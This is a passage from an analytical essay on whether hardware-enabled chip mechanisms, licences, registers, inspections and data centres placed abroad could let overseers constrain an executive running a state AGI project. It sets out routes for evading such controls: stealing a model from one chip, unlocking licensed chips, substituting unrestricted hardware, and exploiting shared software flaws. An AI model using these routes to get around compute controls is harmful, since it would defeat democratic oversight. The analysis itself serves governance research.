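This position makes sense for the product's usual customers, who fear hackers and can rely on the cloud company to guard the building. In a state AGI project, however, the executive guards the building, so an oversight board that relied on today's confidential computing would be using it for a purpose its makers have explicitly ruled out.

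### One chip or a hundred thousand

Physical control helps an executive more if it wants to steal a model, which may require compromising only one chip, than if it wants to escape licences, which requires compromising thousands or millions. Aarne and Petrie add that a few devices are enough to fine-tune a model or run it illicitly on a small scale.

If a project encrypts a finished model so that it works only on approved chips, the executive needs to obtain only a single usable copy from any of them. It can then run the model on machines without these constraints, even if the board later refuses to issue licences. A tamper response gives only limited protection, because it destroys the secrets on one chip while others still hold the same model.

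Waiting does not help the overseers either, because the executive can spend a year working on a single device while the rest of the project follows every rule. Overseers are therefore in a much stronger position before a dangerous model exists than after, which is a good reason to focus on limiting training runs.

Stealing a chip's signing key is less useful if every chip has its own. The thief could make false statements about that chip, but an auditor checking a large training run would compare them with statements from thousands of others.

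To escape licences, the executive has to bypass them on each chip it wants to use. The table shows how long this might take at the rate assumed earlier for the H100, if engineers already have a reliable method and free the same number of chips every day, and if the project can use each chip immediately.

| Chips freed per day | Time until they have performed 10²⁶ FLOP | Time until they have performed 10²⁷ FLOP |
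|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 months | 4.7 years |
| 100 | 170 days | 18 months |
| 1,000 | 54 days | 170 days |
| 10,000 | 17 days | 54 days |

These are illustrations, since the real rate is unknown, but they show that scale can give overseers weeks or months to go to court, hold a vote or persuade engineers to stop. Improving the enclosure lengthens this delay less than proportionally. If each chip takes ten times as long to alter, the project needs only about three times as long to reach the same total computation, because the freed chips are working while engineers alter the rest.

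The executive would also need time to find a reliable method, but overseers should not count on that delay. Like the treaty-breaking state that Aarne and Petrie worry about, the executive could secretly look for a weakness using only a few chips, and defy the legislature only when it was ready. By the time overseers saw an open breach, the slowest part of the work might already be done.

Scale protects the overseers only if the executive has to defeat each chip separately. A flaw in the software that checks the rules might affect every chip at once. *Technical Options* gives another example, in which every chip needs the same secret software to start. One employee of the manufacturer could leak it, giving the executive what it needed for its whole fleet. Designers can avoid that weakness by making each chip depend on its own secret, but they can't be sure they have removed every shared flaw.

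### Chips without the mechanism

An executive may not need to defeat any enclosures. Aarne and Petrie concede that adding enforcement to selected data centres has limited value against someone willing to break the rules openly, because they would also be willing to move the work to chips without the mechanism. This is probably the admission in the flexHEG reports that most weakens the case for using such mechanisms to oversee a state AGI project.

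Older chips are the easiest substitute. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of chips without enforcement mechanisms keeps growing until manufacturers add them. *Technical Options* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power of all installed Nvidia chips grows by a factor of about 2.3 each year. At that rate, a four-year delay would make the stock without mechanisms about 28 times larger. Once every new chip had the mechanism, the older chips would fall to about 8% of total computing power within three years if growth continued, but only because the total had grown, and nearly all of them might still work.

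Aarne and Petrie argue that an international system can tolerate some unrestricted chips, because the actors with the most computing power will still have the most capable models and can use them to defend everyone against weaker actors. This argument fails when the executive is the danger, because the executive would already control the most capable models in the country. An unrestricted model from a generation earlier might still be far better than anything available to the legislature, the courts or the opposition.

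Aarne and Petrie's main answer to hidden stocks of AI chips is a register, which governments would compile from manufacturers' records. Some of the chips could be returned to have the mechanism added. Inspectors would make random visits to data centres and chip factories, and check that registered chipmaking machines were still on the right production line. The register could be nearly complete because a few multinational companies own most AI chips and keep them in a limited number of large data centres. Aarne and Petrie would probably leave out gaming chips, because anyone collecting enough of them for a large cluster would be conspicuous.

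They accept that it would be very hard to prove that a government had no secret data centre, partly because the government might make companies falsify their records. But an executive acting openly does not need a secret data centre, because it can requisition a registered one and use the register to find it.

To close this route, a legislature would have to require the mechanism in the country's commercial data centres as well as in the project's own. Companies that pose no threat to the constitution would then have to pay for protection against their own government. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would accept cost increases of 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level support. Even a nationwide requirement would not cover capacity in other countries. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers can rent this capacity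 to avoid checks that depend on tracking hardware's location. An executive could do the same, though it would have to trust a foreign data centre with its most secret work.

The executive could also have new chips made without the mechanism. The flexHEG designers concede that any chip-producing state could gradually escape the constraints this way. If the mechanism is a separate part added after manufacture, the factory can leave it out, but if it is built into the chip, engineers have to change the design. This is another reason to prefer building it in, even though that takes longer to deploy.

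Overseers have more leverage over a new production line than over older chips. A new line takes years and a great deal of money to build, so a legislature could notice it in the budget and refuse to pay. The line also depends on foreign suppliers. The taxonomy lists TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States as the only makers of the most advanced logic chips, and all three need lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could keep the supply chain divided so that no state could make such chips alone.

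This dependence may not last. The taxonomy cites a model of export controls in which very strict rules backfire by encouraging the other country to develop its own industry. An executive that resented its constrained chips would have a similar motive to build a complete domestic supply chain, and could justify this to the legislature as a way to create jobs and reduce reliance on Taiwan.

Substitution is also a problem for weapons that a state project might produce. Aarne and Petrie observe that if a country's armed forces consist largely of AI systems, whoever controls those systems effectively controls the country. They therefore think hardware guarantees could help keep such forces under democratic, civilian control. But they don't yet know how to prevent an army from replacing the constrained chip in a drone with an ordinary one when a war begins.

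### Inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

The flexHEG designers would combine the hardware with other safeguards, of which inspections are the most developed. Aarne and Petrie propose random visits, tamper-resistant cameras in the data centre, and a log of all periods when a chip was switched off, each of which the owner would have to explain. Failed devices would go to a trusted facility for destruction, so the owner could not keep one to experiment on.

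These measures would make secret tampering with thousands of chips very risky, but an executive acting openly can lock the inspectors out and disconnect the cameras. Inspections still give the overseers a clear warning on the day this happens. If the board renews weekly licences only after a satisfactory inspection, the project would have at most a week of licensed work left. If licences don't depend on inspections, a right of inspection does nothing to slow an executive that openly refuses it.

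Whistleblowers are most useful when a violation needs a large staff. Suppose each person who knows about secret tampering has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 10% with 10 people, 63% with 100, and 95% with 300. Altering a fleet of chips would probably involve far more people than copying one model, so whistleblowers, too, protect licences better than they protect secrets. Careful vetting would lower these figures, as would using AI systems for more of the work.

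Once the executive acts openly, the same engineers have nothing left to report, but they can still refuse to do the work. If even a few people with rare skills refuse, they could delay it considerably. The hardware helps by making those skills necessary. A president would need a workforce to get through 100,000 enclosures, rather than one obedient employee to change a setting.

Under a treaty, each state's intelligence agencies would look for violations by the others. Aarne and Petrie expect them to watch for AI researchers who suddenly change their habits, companies that might be fronts, and unexplained buildings in satellite images. Inside one country, the intelligence agencies work for the executive. Foreign agencies might find a secret data centre, but they might keep the discovery to themselves, and a legislature might not believe them if they shared it.

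Some of this evidence is available without spies. According to the taxonomy, infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, and electricity use can give a rough estimate of its computing power. A legislature or a newspaper could obtain some of these data, which would show that a large computing site existed but not what it was computing. The taxonomy found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms.

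Aarne and Petrie cite Operation Outside the Box, in which Israel destroyed a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007, as a precedent for intelligence work. Israel bombed the site before international inspectors had seen it, and the intelligence mattered because Israel had an air force and was prepared to act. A legislature that discovered a secret data centre would have to depend on courts, officials and perhaps soldiers to close it.

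### Disabling the chips or putting them abroad

Disabling a chip when someone tampers with it is the only response that still works after the inspectors have left and the executive has openly stopped complying. The risk of losing a chip at each attempt also makes the delays in the table more plausible. But the executive may have perfected its tampering method in advance, and disabling chips cannot recover a model that has already escaped. It also has no effect on chips that never had an enclosure. If commercial data centres hold many of those, an executive that lost all its constrained chips might resume work within weeks.

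Placing data centres in several countries puts part of the hardware outside the executive's physical control. MacAskill's plan for an international project would put half of them outside the United States. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together. Spreading the hardware this way withstands open defiance better than any other response, because a president cannot give orders to another country's guards and would have to persuade the host government, threaten it or use force.

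The protection depends on what share of the project's chips is at home. Suppose a project has a million H100s, and the executive seizes the domestic half and frees them from their licences. Those chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days, compared with a day and a half for the full million. If only a tenth were at home, the same work would take two weeks. To delay the executive by months, the partners would have to keep nearly all the chips abroad, and a legislature might be unwilling to put so much of its country's most important technology outside its own control.

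Moving the machines also gives the host government the physical control that the executive has lost. A host could try to extract the model or unlock the chips for its own use, and the flexHEG designers' doubts about enclosures apply to a host as well. Joint guards would make this harder to do secretly, but they might not be able to resist the host's army. The arrangement also covers only the project's own hardware, so a president who could not get into a data centre in Japan could still requisition a commercial one in Texas.
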